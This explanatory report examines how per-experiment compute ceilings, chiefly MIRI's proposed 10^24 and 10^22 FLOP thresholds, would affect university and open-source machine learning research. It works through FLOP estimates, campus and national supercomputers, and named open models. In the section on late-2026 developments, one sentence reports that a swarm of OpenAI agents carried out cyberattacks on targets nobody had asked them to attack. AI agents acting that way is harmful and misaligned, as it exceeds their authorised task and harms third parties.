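# How per-experiment compute ceilings would affect academic and open machine learning research

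## What is a per-experiment compute ceiling, and who has proposed one?

A per-experiment compute ceiling is a fixed limit on the number of arithmetic operations that any single machine learning experiment may use. It is part of a wider debate about halting or slowing AI development by international agreement. Drafters of such an agreement must specify which research has to stop and which may continue, and a compute limit is a simple way to do that. The limit would apply to everyone who trains models, including university groups, non-profit institutes and volunteers who have never worked on frontier models.

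How much a ceiling would restrict academic and open researchers depends on where it is set, and the published drafts set it low. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations; a run of that size costs about a million dollars. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used more than ten times that much compute.

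### Counting the operations

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, and the training program corrects the parameters slightly after each batch. In post-training, developers adapt the model by fine-tuning it on selected examples, or by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing what worked. Inference means running the model without changing it, as when someone asks a chatbot a question.

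Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for a training run measures the compute it used. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. A slow machine can reach any total number of FLOP if it runs for long enough.

Two rough estimates cover most cases. One starts from the model:

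compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters costs about twice as much, so four more. A model with 7 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. (Some models activate only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.)

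The other estimate starts from the hardware:

compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because they spend some of their time waiting for data or for each other. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s when it works with 8-bit numbers, so a cluster of 16 at 50% utilisation delivers 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over a week and 10^24 FLOP in about two years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives 730 days for the same cluster to reach 10^24. A developer who wanted to reach 10^24 in a month would need about 390 chips.

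These times are somewhat optimistic for a research group. An H100 runs at half the speed with 16-bit numbers, and code that hasn't been carefully tuned wastes more of the chip's capacity. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the same cluster needs about 18 days for 10^22 FLOP and five years for 10^24. Precision doesn't change the number of operations, so it would affect how long a group takes to reach a ceiling set in FLOP but not the ceiling itself.

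### Ceilings, thresholds, bands and caps

If a group of universities wanted to train a model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a per-experiment ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would forbid the run, regardless of who proposed it or why. A reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP would allow it if the universities notified an authority, documented the model or tested it. The compute thresholds in European and American law are of this second kind.

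An approval band is a range below a ceiling in which training runs need permission. If the ceiling were 10^24 and the band began at 10^22, the universities could train their model only if an authority approved the run in advance and then monitored it. A hardware cap limits how many chips anyone may hold or link together without supervision, regardless of what the chips are used for. Universities with 200 H100s in one room would be subject to it even if they used them only for weather forecasting.

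The word "experiment" also needs a definition. Researchers often train many variants of a model to compare settings, and a hundred runs of 10^21 FLOP each total 10^23. A ceiling between those two figures would allow the project if runs were counted separately but not if they were added together. The definition also has to include or exclude inference, because a study that only runs existing models, to test them or to generate data, can still use a great deal of compute. The drafts published so far set their limits by training compute, so they are narrower than a ceiling on every kind of experiment would be.

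### The published numbers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would not need approval.

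Post-training would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, about ten weeks of computing on the 16-chip cluster. People could keep using models that existed when the agreement took effect, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and could adapt them within the post-training limit. For runs in the approval band, *Article IV* of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require developers to submit all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP before starting. The agreement would also restrict research on some subjects and allow exemptions.

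The hardware cap is 16 H100-equivalents, and owners of larger clusters would have to move them into monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, puts the price of 16 such chips at roughly $500,000 and compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A lab just under the cap could pass 10^22 FLOP, where the approval band begins, in about a week with no inspector present, so the approval rule would depend at that scale on researchers declaring their own runs. MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably cannot be monitored reliably.

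A 2023 draft treaty had proposed the same ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, as a "Moratorium Threshold". Its lower threshold, the "Danger Threshold", was 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's, and the 16-chip cluster would cross it in about 17 hours. Developers of models between the two thresholds would have had to show that they were following safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. The 2023 draft was also stricter about existing models, since it would have prohibited possessing or using any system above the ceiling as well as training new ones.

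| | 2023 draft treaty | MIRI's agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling on training | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Separate ceiling on post-training | None | 10^23 FLOP |
| Conditions begin at | 10^21 FLOP (proof of safeguards) | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) |
| Hardware | Governments report large concentrations of chips | Supervision above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Existing models above the ceiling | Banned | Allowed |

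### Why the numbers are so low

MIRI's ceiling is below the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models that were near the frontier in 2025. One reason they set the ceiling lower is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. They do not say that the two existing models are dangerous.

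Scaling laws, the usual forecasting tool, do not settle the matter. These formulas, fitted to small training runs, predict how a model's error in predicting text will fall as compute grows. MIRI points out that this error means little until someone links it to real abilities, which is notoriously hard. The formulas also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving fast.

A ceiling that is too low would forgo a lot of useful AI, but a far worse mistake would be to set it so high that it allows the system the agreement exists to prevent. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It adds that the most advanced models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. By late 2025, it notes, AI companies were saying they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and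 chemical weapons, and there were anecdotal signs that AI was speeding up AI research.

The ceiling is less severe than it looks, at least at the outset, partly because of the delay before it would take effect. MIRI expected an agreement to take effect one to two years after it wrote, and cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. On that estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the start of the agreement would match one of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 2025 efficiency, about the level of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The ceiling would therefore permit new models roughly as good as the near-frontier models of 2025, if an authority approved them.

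Some considerations favor higher thresholds. Inspectors would notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP far more easily than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24, though MIRI says it gave this little weight. It did want the lower threshold to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and 10^22 FLOP meets that goal. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so an ordinary PC would have to train continuously for one to three years to reach the threshold.

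These reasons support a ceiling, but they don't establish that it should be 10^24 FLOP. A reader who accepts every premise could still choose 10^25 out of greater concern for the research that would be lost, or 10^23 out of greater fear. MIRI calls its own choice a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with algorithms that someone develops illegally afterwards. The thresholds are its "current best guess", and negotiators could change them.

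### What makes a ceiling attractive as a definition

A compute ceiling is an indirect way to restrict dangerous capabilities. Restricting them directly would be ideal, but MIRI argues that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain. A researcher can calculate a planned run's FLOP from the model's size and the amount of data, and so know in advance whether the run is legal. Inspectors who monitor the chips can check the total from outside. Compute also tracks cost and, roughly, capability.

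A ceiling also avoids disputes about the content of research, because a reviewer only has to check the arithmetic for an experiment's compute. MIRI's separate restrictions on research cover, among other things, training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". Somebody has to decide what counts as significant, often before the researcher knows whether the method works.

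This advantage applies only to the ceiling, not to the approval band beneath it. MIRI envisages that monitors would allow runs in the band to use algorithms that predate the agreement and would flag anything newer, so the monitors would have to read the code and judge which algorithms are new.

Counting operations also requires judgement. MIRI itself lists ambiguities in FLOP accounting among the weaknesses of the approach, along with capability gains from better data, post-training and heavier use of inference. The 2023 draft defined a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most large-scale training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a literal reading would have excluded most of the arithmetic the draft was meant to limit.

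### Where things stand at the end of 2026

No government appears to have put a per-experiment compute ceiling into force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist, and a year later the agreement was still a plan. In autumn 2026, the heads of AI companies began to ask for limits of their own.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI developer Anthropic, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments. He gave no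 figure in FLOP for any of these steps, and he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other company leaders soon joined the call. The commentator Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed.

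In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closer to a numerical limit, but in a different unit. He proposed that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a stronger model. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not propose that range as the limit in the quoted passage.

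His choice of unit matters for a compute ceiling because perplexity reflects improvements in method that a count of operations misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks perplexity is a much better guide than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If that is right, and if Amodei is right that progress sped up sharply in the summer of 2026, then MIRI's allowance of threefold a year is probably too small, and 10^24 FLOP now achieves more than MIRI assumed. MIRI had already noted that recent data pointed to a faster trend.

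A perplexity limit would lose much of the simplicity of a compute ceiling, though. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes a naive comparison misleading. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea on balance but show that a company could game it. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Subtler tricks would be harder to spot, so competent auditors would have to read the training algorithms and the data. They also worry about "overhang", a stock of better methods that companies would discover but not use, which could allow a sudden leap in capability if the limit lapsed. A compute ceiling has the same problem unless something else restrains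 algorithmic research.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed five principles for legislation. As Parekh summarises them, they include a waiting period before a company may use a much stronger model to improve the next one, and capability thresholds that would block training where safety had not kept up. The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days in law, and Anthropic is voluntarily adopting one of 14 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic has also put off pre-training its next model until at least January.

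Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They refer to limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" and call it imperative to continue building smarter AI. Such a limit applies to the finished system, so a researcher could not check a planned experiment against it as they could against a ceiling set in FLOP.

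Critics who want a halt were unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to a car in thick fog near a precipice slowing from 90 km/h to 85, much the same picture as MIRI uses. Others have looked for a compute limit that stops short of a ceiling. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies shift compute away from capabilities research, under a cap of 15%, and roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. Their cap governs how a company divides its compute but does not limit the size of any single run.

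Larsen and Dean propose a cap for AI companies, and Amodei's framework, in Parekh's account, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Neither would bind a university. MIRI's thresholds make no such distinction, so the 10^22 FLOP threshold would apply to a doctoral student's training run just as it would to Anthropic's.

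## How much compute do university experiments use?

A doctoral student with typical equipment would struggle to reach 10^22 FLOP in one training run. According to surveys of published papers, the usual set-up is about four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most machine learning. Four GPUs of the most common type would need more than seven months to complete a run of that size. Some academic groups, though, can apply for time on public machines with thousands of GPUs, where the same run could take a few hours.

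### The typical paper

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers about foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. These came from the 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and their share of accepted papers rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. The study used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to extract the hardware details from each paper, and 229 first authors answered a survey about 312 of their papers.

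The median paper used four GPUs, which is a better guide to ordinary research than the mean of 46. A handful of huge clusters probably raised the mean. About a thousand papers gave a count, and a single one with about 30,000 GPUs would be enough to produce the standard deviation of 933 and add about 30 to the mean. One misread number would have the same effect, which is a real possibility when a language model reads thousands of PDFs.

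About three-quarters of the papers had a senior author at a university. Academic and industry papers did not differ significantly in the number of GPUs they used, but when Hao and colleagues compared total speed, companies dominated the top of the range. In the survey, the median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days.

Many of these papers involve no training. Hao and colleagues classed 48.7% as mainly about inference, 36.1% as mainly about post-training and 13.3% as mainly about pre-training. The inference papers would fall outside the published ceilings, and the post-training papers would be subject to MIRI's lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. The pre-training papers reported significantly more GPUs than the rest, so the overall median understates GPU use in the group most exposed to the ceilings. The split is approximate because GPT-4o mini assigned each paper to one phase from its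 title and abstract, and many papers involve more than one.

The figure of four GPUs rests on incomplete reporting, since only about one paper in six states how many GPUs it used. Hao and colleagues compared the published count with the author's own account for 140 papers. 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and 15% had used fewer. Some had run experiments that were left out of the final paper. Others had used several clusters but described only the one that ran most of the experiments. GPT-4o mini, which extracted the counts, also missed some. It found a GPU count in 116 of the surveyed papers, while human readers found one in 172.

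True use is probably somewhat higher than the papers suggest, but perhaps not by much for the typical project. The researchers themselves also most often reported using between one and four GPUs.

A newer and larger study found almost the same result for language research. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper with enough detail, they took the largest set-up described and multiplied the number of GPUs by the chip's peak speed at 16-bit precision. The median in 2025 was 1.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, equal to four Nvidia A100s, which was also the most common chip in Hao's sample. In 2025, 49% of papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, up from about 15% in 2020.

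Large clusters remained unusual. Among 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 36% used one or two GPUs, about half used three to eight, and 11.7% used nine or more.

An older survey, in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024), asked academics what compute they had access to, not what they had used. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. That matters because renting chips for a month is the obvious way for a small group to run an experiment too large for its own hardware.

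### From four GPUs to FLOP

An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, about a third of an H100's. If four of them run at 40% utilisation, without pause, for the whole of a median project, the sum is as follows:

4 GPUs × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s

123 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^7 seconds

5 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 1.06 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^21 FLOP

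This is an upper bound for a project of that length on that hardware. The 123 days cover the whole project, including time spent reading, writing code and drafting the paper, when the GPUs may be idle or used by others. Underreported hardware would instead make the estimate too low. A group that had eight A100s could reach about 10^22 FLOP, but only if they ran continuously.

The total also covers every experiment in the project, including failures and variants, whereas a ceiling would apply to each experiment separately. Four A100s perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in a day and 3 × 10^20 in a week. A week-long run would therefore use about a third of the 2023 draft treaty's lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP and less than a thirtieth of the compute at which MIRI's approval band begins. The four chips would need 63 years to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

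Even a well-equipped group would have to make a deliberate effort to reach 10^22 FLOP. A server with eight H100s, again at 40% utilisation, would take 36 days. In 2025, 88% of the language papers that gave a GPU count used eight or fewer, and H100s were still in the minority. Few of those papers can have included a run in the approval band, since it would have occupied the group's whole server for more than a month. Chen and colleagues cannot confirm this directly, because they measured how fast each set-up was, not how long it ran. When they checked 240 papers by hand, only 92 gave any information about how much compute the work had used.

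However, ordinary research is moving towards the threshold. The median set-up in Chen's sample was almost fourteen times as fast in 2025 as in 2020, mainly because researchers had newer chips and moved from one or two GPUs to somewhat larger groups. If that growth of about 70% a year continued, a week-long run on median hardware would cross 10^22 FLOP in about 2032. MIRI's agreement might last for decades, so a threshold that affects almost no one at first could affect ordinary doctoral work while the agreement is still in force, unless the agreement also slowed the supply of chips to universities.

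Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers in Chen's sample that reported the most GPU capacity accounted for 84% to 90% of the total each year, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. A ceiling that stopped some of the largest experiments would therefore not directly affect most of the frequently cited papers. The indirect effect could be larger, because small projects often start from models that someone else trained. Hao and colleagues found that foundation-model researchers most often used Meta's open-weight LLaMA models, which no ordinary university group could have pre-trained.

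### Campus clusters

Four GPUs are often a small share of a machine that a whole university uses. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined high-performance computing at more than 50 leading American institutions. It puts even the most powerful university-owned machines at roughly 0.1 to 10 petaflops (one petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), though it describes a few faster ones. Purdue's Gautschi cluster peaks at about 10 petaflops. Frontera, at the University of Texas at Austin, was the fastest machine on any American campus, at 23.5 petaflops.

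Those numbers are a poor guide to how quickly a cluster would reach a compute ceiling. They mostly follow the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, which tests machines on 64-bit arithmetic. An A100 or H100 is about fifteen times faster at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. A 10-petaflop cluster made entirely of these chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about two days. Frontera ranks much higher as a scientific computer than as a machine for training AI, because it has more than 17,000 ordinary processors and only 360 GPUs.

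GPU counts are more informative where universities publish them. Texas A&M is spending $45 million on a system with 760 GPUs of the H100's generation. If one group used the whole system at 40% utilisation, a training run would cross 10^22 FLOP in about nine hours and 10^24 in 38 days. A university could therefore exceed MIRI's ceiling with hardware on its own campus, but the run would occupy the entire system for more than a month.

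Shu and colleagues estimate that the capacity of university clusters is growing by about 18% a year, against 43% at the national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, capacity doubles roughly every four years at universities, every two at the laboratories and every 14 months in industry. University capacity is also growing far more slowly than the speed of the median set-up in language papers. Both growth rates can be right, because the university estimate covers whole campus machines, which serve every discipline, while the figure from language papers covers the GPUs that a particular group of researchers reported.

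Access to clusters varies widely in other countries. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) counts 87 academic clusters. About 86% of universities have at least one, compared with 21% of universities of applied sciences, which focus on professional training. Fourteen of the clusters are in the TOP500, and five of those rely mainly on GPUs. Ten clusters serve only particular research groups, and another twelve generally require outside users to have a proposal approved by peer review.

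### National machines

The next step up is a government-funded machine shared by researchers across the country. Researchers in the United States mainly get access to such machines through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives them time on supercomputers, most of which already existed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the machines in the initial pilot had a combined peak speed of 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times that of four A100s.

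At 40% utilisation, the whole pilot would have run at 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, it could have reached MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 660,000 seconds, or just under eight days. It would have entered the approval band in less than two hours.

No project could have done this, because the pilot could never allocate all of that capacity. The machines belonged to six separate centres and were used much of the time for other science. CSET added up the hours that AI projects actually received, excluding some that were not tied to a particular machine, and estimated a total of about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed. At 40% utilisation the total is 1.3 × 10^24. The national programme's early allocations to AI projects would together have amounted to little more than one training run at MIRI's ceiling.

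NAIRR has since gained users, but its peak speed has fallen. The Summit supercomputer, which supplied 87.5% of the initial capacity, was due to close in October 2024 and is not among the GPU systems that NAIRR Pilot (2025) listed in September 2025. The listed systems include about 1,360 chips of the H100's generation and more than 1,700 older, slower ones. Their combined peak is roughly 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, less than half the original figure. Together, they would need about 18 days to perform 10^24 FLOP.

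This total is approximate. It leaves out commercial clouds, and a 2026 version of the NAIRR Pilot list marks the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause". It also depends on whether one counts whole machines or only the part that NAIRR offers. The list gives 456 chips for DeltaAI, while NCSA, the Illinois centre that runs it, gives 608. The fall in peak speed also does not prove that researchers have less compute available, since AI projects could use Summit for only a fraction of its running time.

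The programme has become permanent. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced an operations centre for it in September 2026. By then, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects.

Britain has put more of its capacity into one place. Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol runs, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UKRI, the British government's main research funder. Each GH200 contains a GPU of the H100's generation, so the machine has a peak of about 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the whole NAIRR pilot had at its start. It could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over five days. Cambridge has a second machine, Zenith, which replaced an older one in October 2026. The government plans to expand the national programme to twenty times its early-2025 capacity by 2030.

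Continental Europe has even larger machines. Switzerland's Alps has more than 10,000 GH200 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in roughly three days. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 and could reach it in a little over one day.

| Hardware | Peak speed at 16 bits (FLOP/s) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four A100s (median language paper, 2025) | 1.2 × 10^15 | 232 days | 63 years |
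| 16 H100s (MIRI's hardware cap) | 1.6 × 10^16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| Texas A&M's 760 GPUs | 7.6 × 10^17 | 9 hours | 38 days |
| NAIRR's listed GPUs, September 2025 | about 1.6 × 10^18 | 4 hours | 18 days |
| NAIRR pilot, early 2024 | 3.8 × 10^18 | 2 hours | 8 days |
| Isambard-AI | 5.4 × 10^18 | 1¼ hours | 5 days |

All the times assume 40% utilisation and a single user. The NAIRR rows are the least realistic, because utilisation may be lower on machines designed for simulations and a run cannot easily spread across centres in different states.

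### What a single project can get

For a ceiling, the share of a machine that one group receives matters more than the machine's size. In Britain, Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists a "Gateway" award of up to 10,000 GPU hours and a larger scheme that awards 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours in priority areas such as medical research and nuclear fusion. At 40% utilisation, one GPU hour on Isambard-AI is about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

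The Gateway award, meant partly for people who have never used an AI supercomputer, provides about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A beginner who used all of it on one run would need approval under MIRI's agreement, although most will presumably divide it among many tests. The award lasts three months, which is enough to run between four and five GPUs continuously. The median paper uses a similar number of chips, but the award provides more than the median project's 5 × 10^21 FLOP because each of its chips is about three times as fast. The largest awards, at 1.4 million GPU-hours, provide about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice MIRI's ceiling.

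Some projects have used much of that range. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes ten of the roughly 1,000 projects that Isambard-AI hosted in its first year, and gives the hours used by several of them.

| Project | GPU hours | Approximate total (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapting a weather model to map UK air pollution (Manchester) | 384 | 5.5 × 10^20 |
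| More than 600 financial forecasting models (Manchester and UCL) | 50,000 | 7 × 10^22 |
| Models of human movement, from first-person video (Bristol) | 180,000 | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| Language models for Welsh, Irish and other UK languages (UCL) | over 500,000 | over 7 × 10^23 |

The university picked these projects to showcase the machine, so they are not a representative sample, and the totals cover whole projects rather than individual runs. The financial project's total is seven times the lower limit of MIRI's approval band. Divided evenly among its 600 models, though, that total comes to about 10^20 FLOP each, which four A100s could perform in under three days. The project would therefore need approval only if the rule added its runs together instead of counting them separately.

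It is harder to show that the video and language projects would have stayed under 10^22 FLOP, because a run that used even a tenth of either project's total would have exceeded it. Neither project reached 10^24 FLOP by this estimate, so MIRI's ceiling would have allowed both, subject to approval. A ceiling of 10^23 FLOP might have stopped the language project, depending on how the team divided its hours among runs.

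American awards are less standardised. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on what a project could request. Applicants for time on Summit had to expect to need at least 20% of the machine. A group training a model on that share of Summit at 40% utilisation would have crossed 10^22 FLOP, and so entered the approval band, in about eleven hours.

### Which university?

Access to these machines is uneven. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at "R1" universities, those with the most research activity, made up about 71% of users of America's shared national systems between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. In Britain, 43 universities ran 414 projects in the early phase of the national AI programme, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). A survey for the British government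 found that national facilities supply just under a third of the computing that academics use. That share may be an overestimate, because the survey invitations tended to reach people who already used the national machines.

*U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research* (Albertson, 2026) reported that more than 14 universities in ten American states formed a consortium in October 2026 to build and share top-tier computing. A member with only a few GPUs of its own could then take part in much larger experiments, so a survey of its own equipment would understate the compute available to its researchers.

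A "typical university budget" therefore has no single value. The 16 H100s that MIRI compares to a well-funded lab's cluster are about thirteen times as fast as the median set-up in recent language papers, and Isambard-AI is more than 300 times as fast as those 16 H100s. A week-long run on four A100s uses 3 × 10^20 FLOP, while the largest British award provides nearly 7,000 times as much compute. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would protect the median researcher with room to spare, but it would have to be above 2 × 10^24 FLOP to protect a national consortium that put its whole award into one model.

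## Which academic and open-source projects would each ceiling stop?

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would stop few academic and open-source projects, but those few include the largest fully open language models and two prominent biology models. A ceiling of 10^23 would also have stopped BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand volunteer researchers built on a French public supercomputer. A ceiling of 10^22 would also stop some experiments on how training shapes a model. A ceiling of 10^20 would stop even a particle-physics model with about 400 million parameters.

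Most of the figures below are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, from the developers' own counts. Several newer models are "mixtures of experts", for which the formula includes only the parameters active on each token. Where developers report GPU hours instead, the estimates assume 40% utilisation.

### Fully open models from universities and non-profits

A fully open model is released with its training data and code as well as its weights, so that others can study or repeat the training. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights but withhold much of the rest. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pre-training, classes 14 of its 41 models as open source or reproducible and the other 27 as open-weight. As examples of fully open developers, Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists the non-profits EleutherAI and Ai2, the company Hugging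 Face, and Marin, a project run by the non-profit Open Athena.

University consortia also build such models. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe two models that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. For the larger one, with 70 billion parameters, the arithmetic is:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

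The team's more detailed estimate for the larger Apertus model is 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The run took about 6 million GPU hours on up to 4,096 GPUs in the Swiss supercomputer Alps. MIRI's ceiling would have forbidden it, since it used almost seven times the permitted compute. The smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion parameters and the same amount of training text, comes to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and could have gone ahead with approval.

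Ai2's Olmo 3 32B is closer to the ceiling. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that pre-training the model took about 1.05 million H100 hours, or roughly 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the time from the start of training to the evaluation of a finished reasoning model at 56 days on 1,024 H100s, and the cost at $2.75 million.

Marin's largest model finished pre-training on 5 November 2026. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, which makes 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated the computing time, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), and the model is meant for academic research. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have stopped the flagship models of Ai2, Marin and the Swiss consortium.

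Some of that loss might be temporary, because smaller runs catch up. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball, a Marin model with 2 billion active parameters, beats the older Marin 32B on the tests that Marin 32B was launched with, using about a tenth as much compute. Snowball used 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so Marin 32B must have used about 1.2 × 10^24. MIRI's ceiling would have blocked Marin 32B but allowed Snowball. However, Snowball is still nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size. It also improved on Marin 32B through better methods, which MIRI's agreement would restrict separately.

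Marin's other published runs are smaller. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) lists two at about 10^23 FLOP. One trained a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active. The other trained the largest model in Delphi, Marin's suite for studying how performance changes with scale.

| Model | Arithmetic | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 12B (EleutherAI, 2023) | 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 |
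| Hubble 8B (university-led, 2025) | 6 × 8 billion × 500 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Delphi, largest run (Marin, 2026) | 6 × 25 billion × 600 billion | 9 × 10^22 |
| Snowball (Marin, 2026) | 6 × 2 billion active × 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM (BigScience, 2022) | 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 8B (Swiss consortium, 2025) | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Olmo 3 32B (Ai2, 2025) | 1.05 million H100 hours at 40% | 1.5 × 10^24 |
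| Marin 535B (Marin, 2026) | 6 × 23 billion active × 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss consortium, 2025) | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

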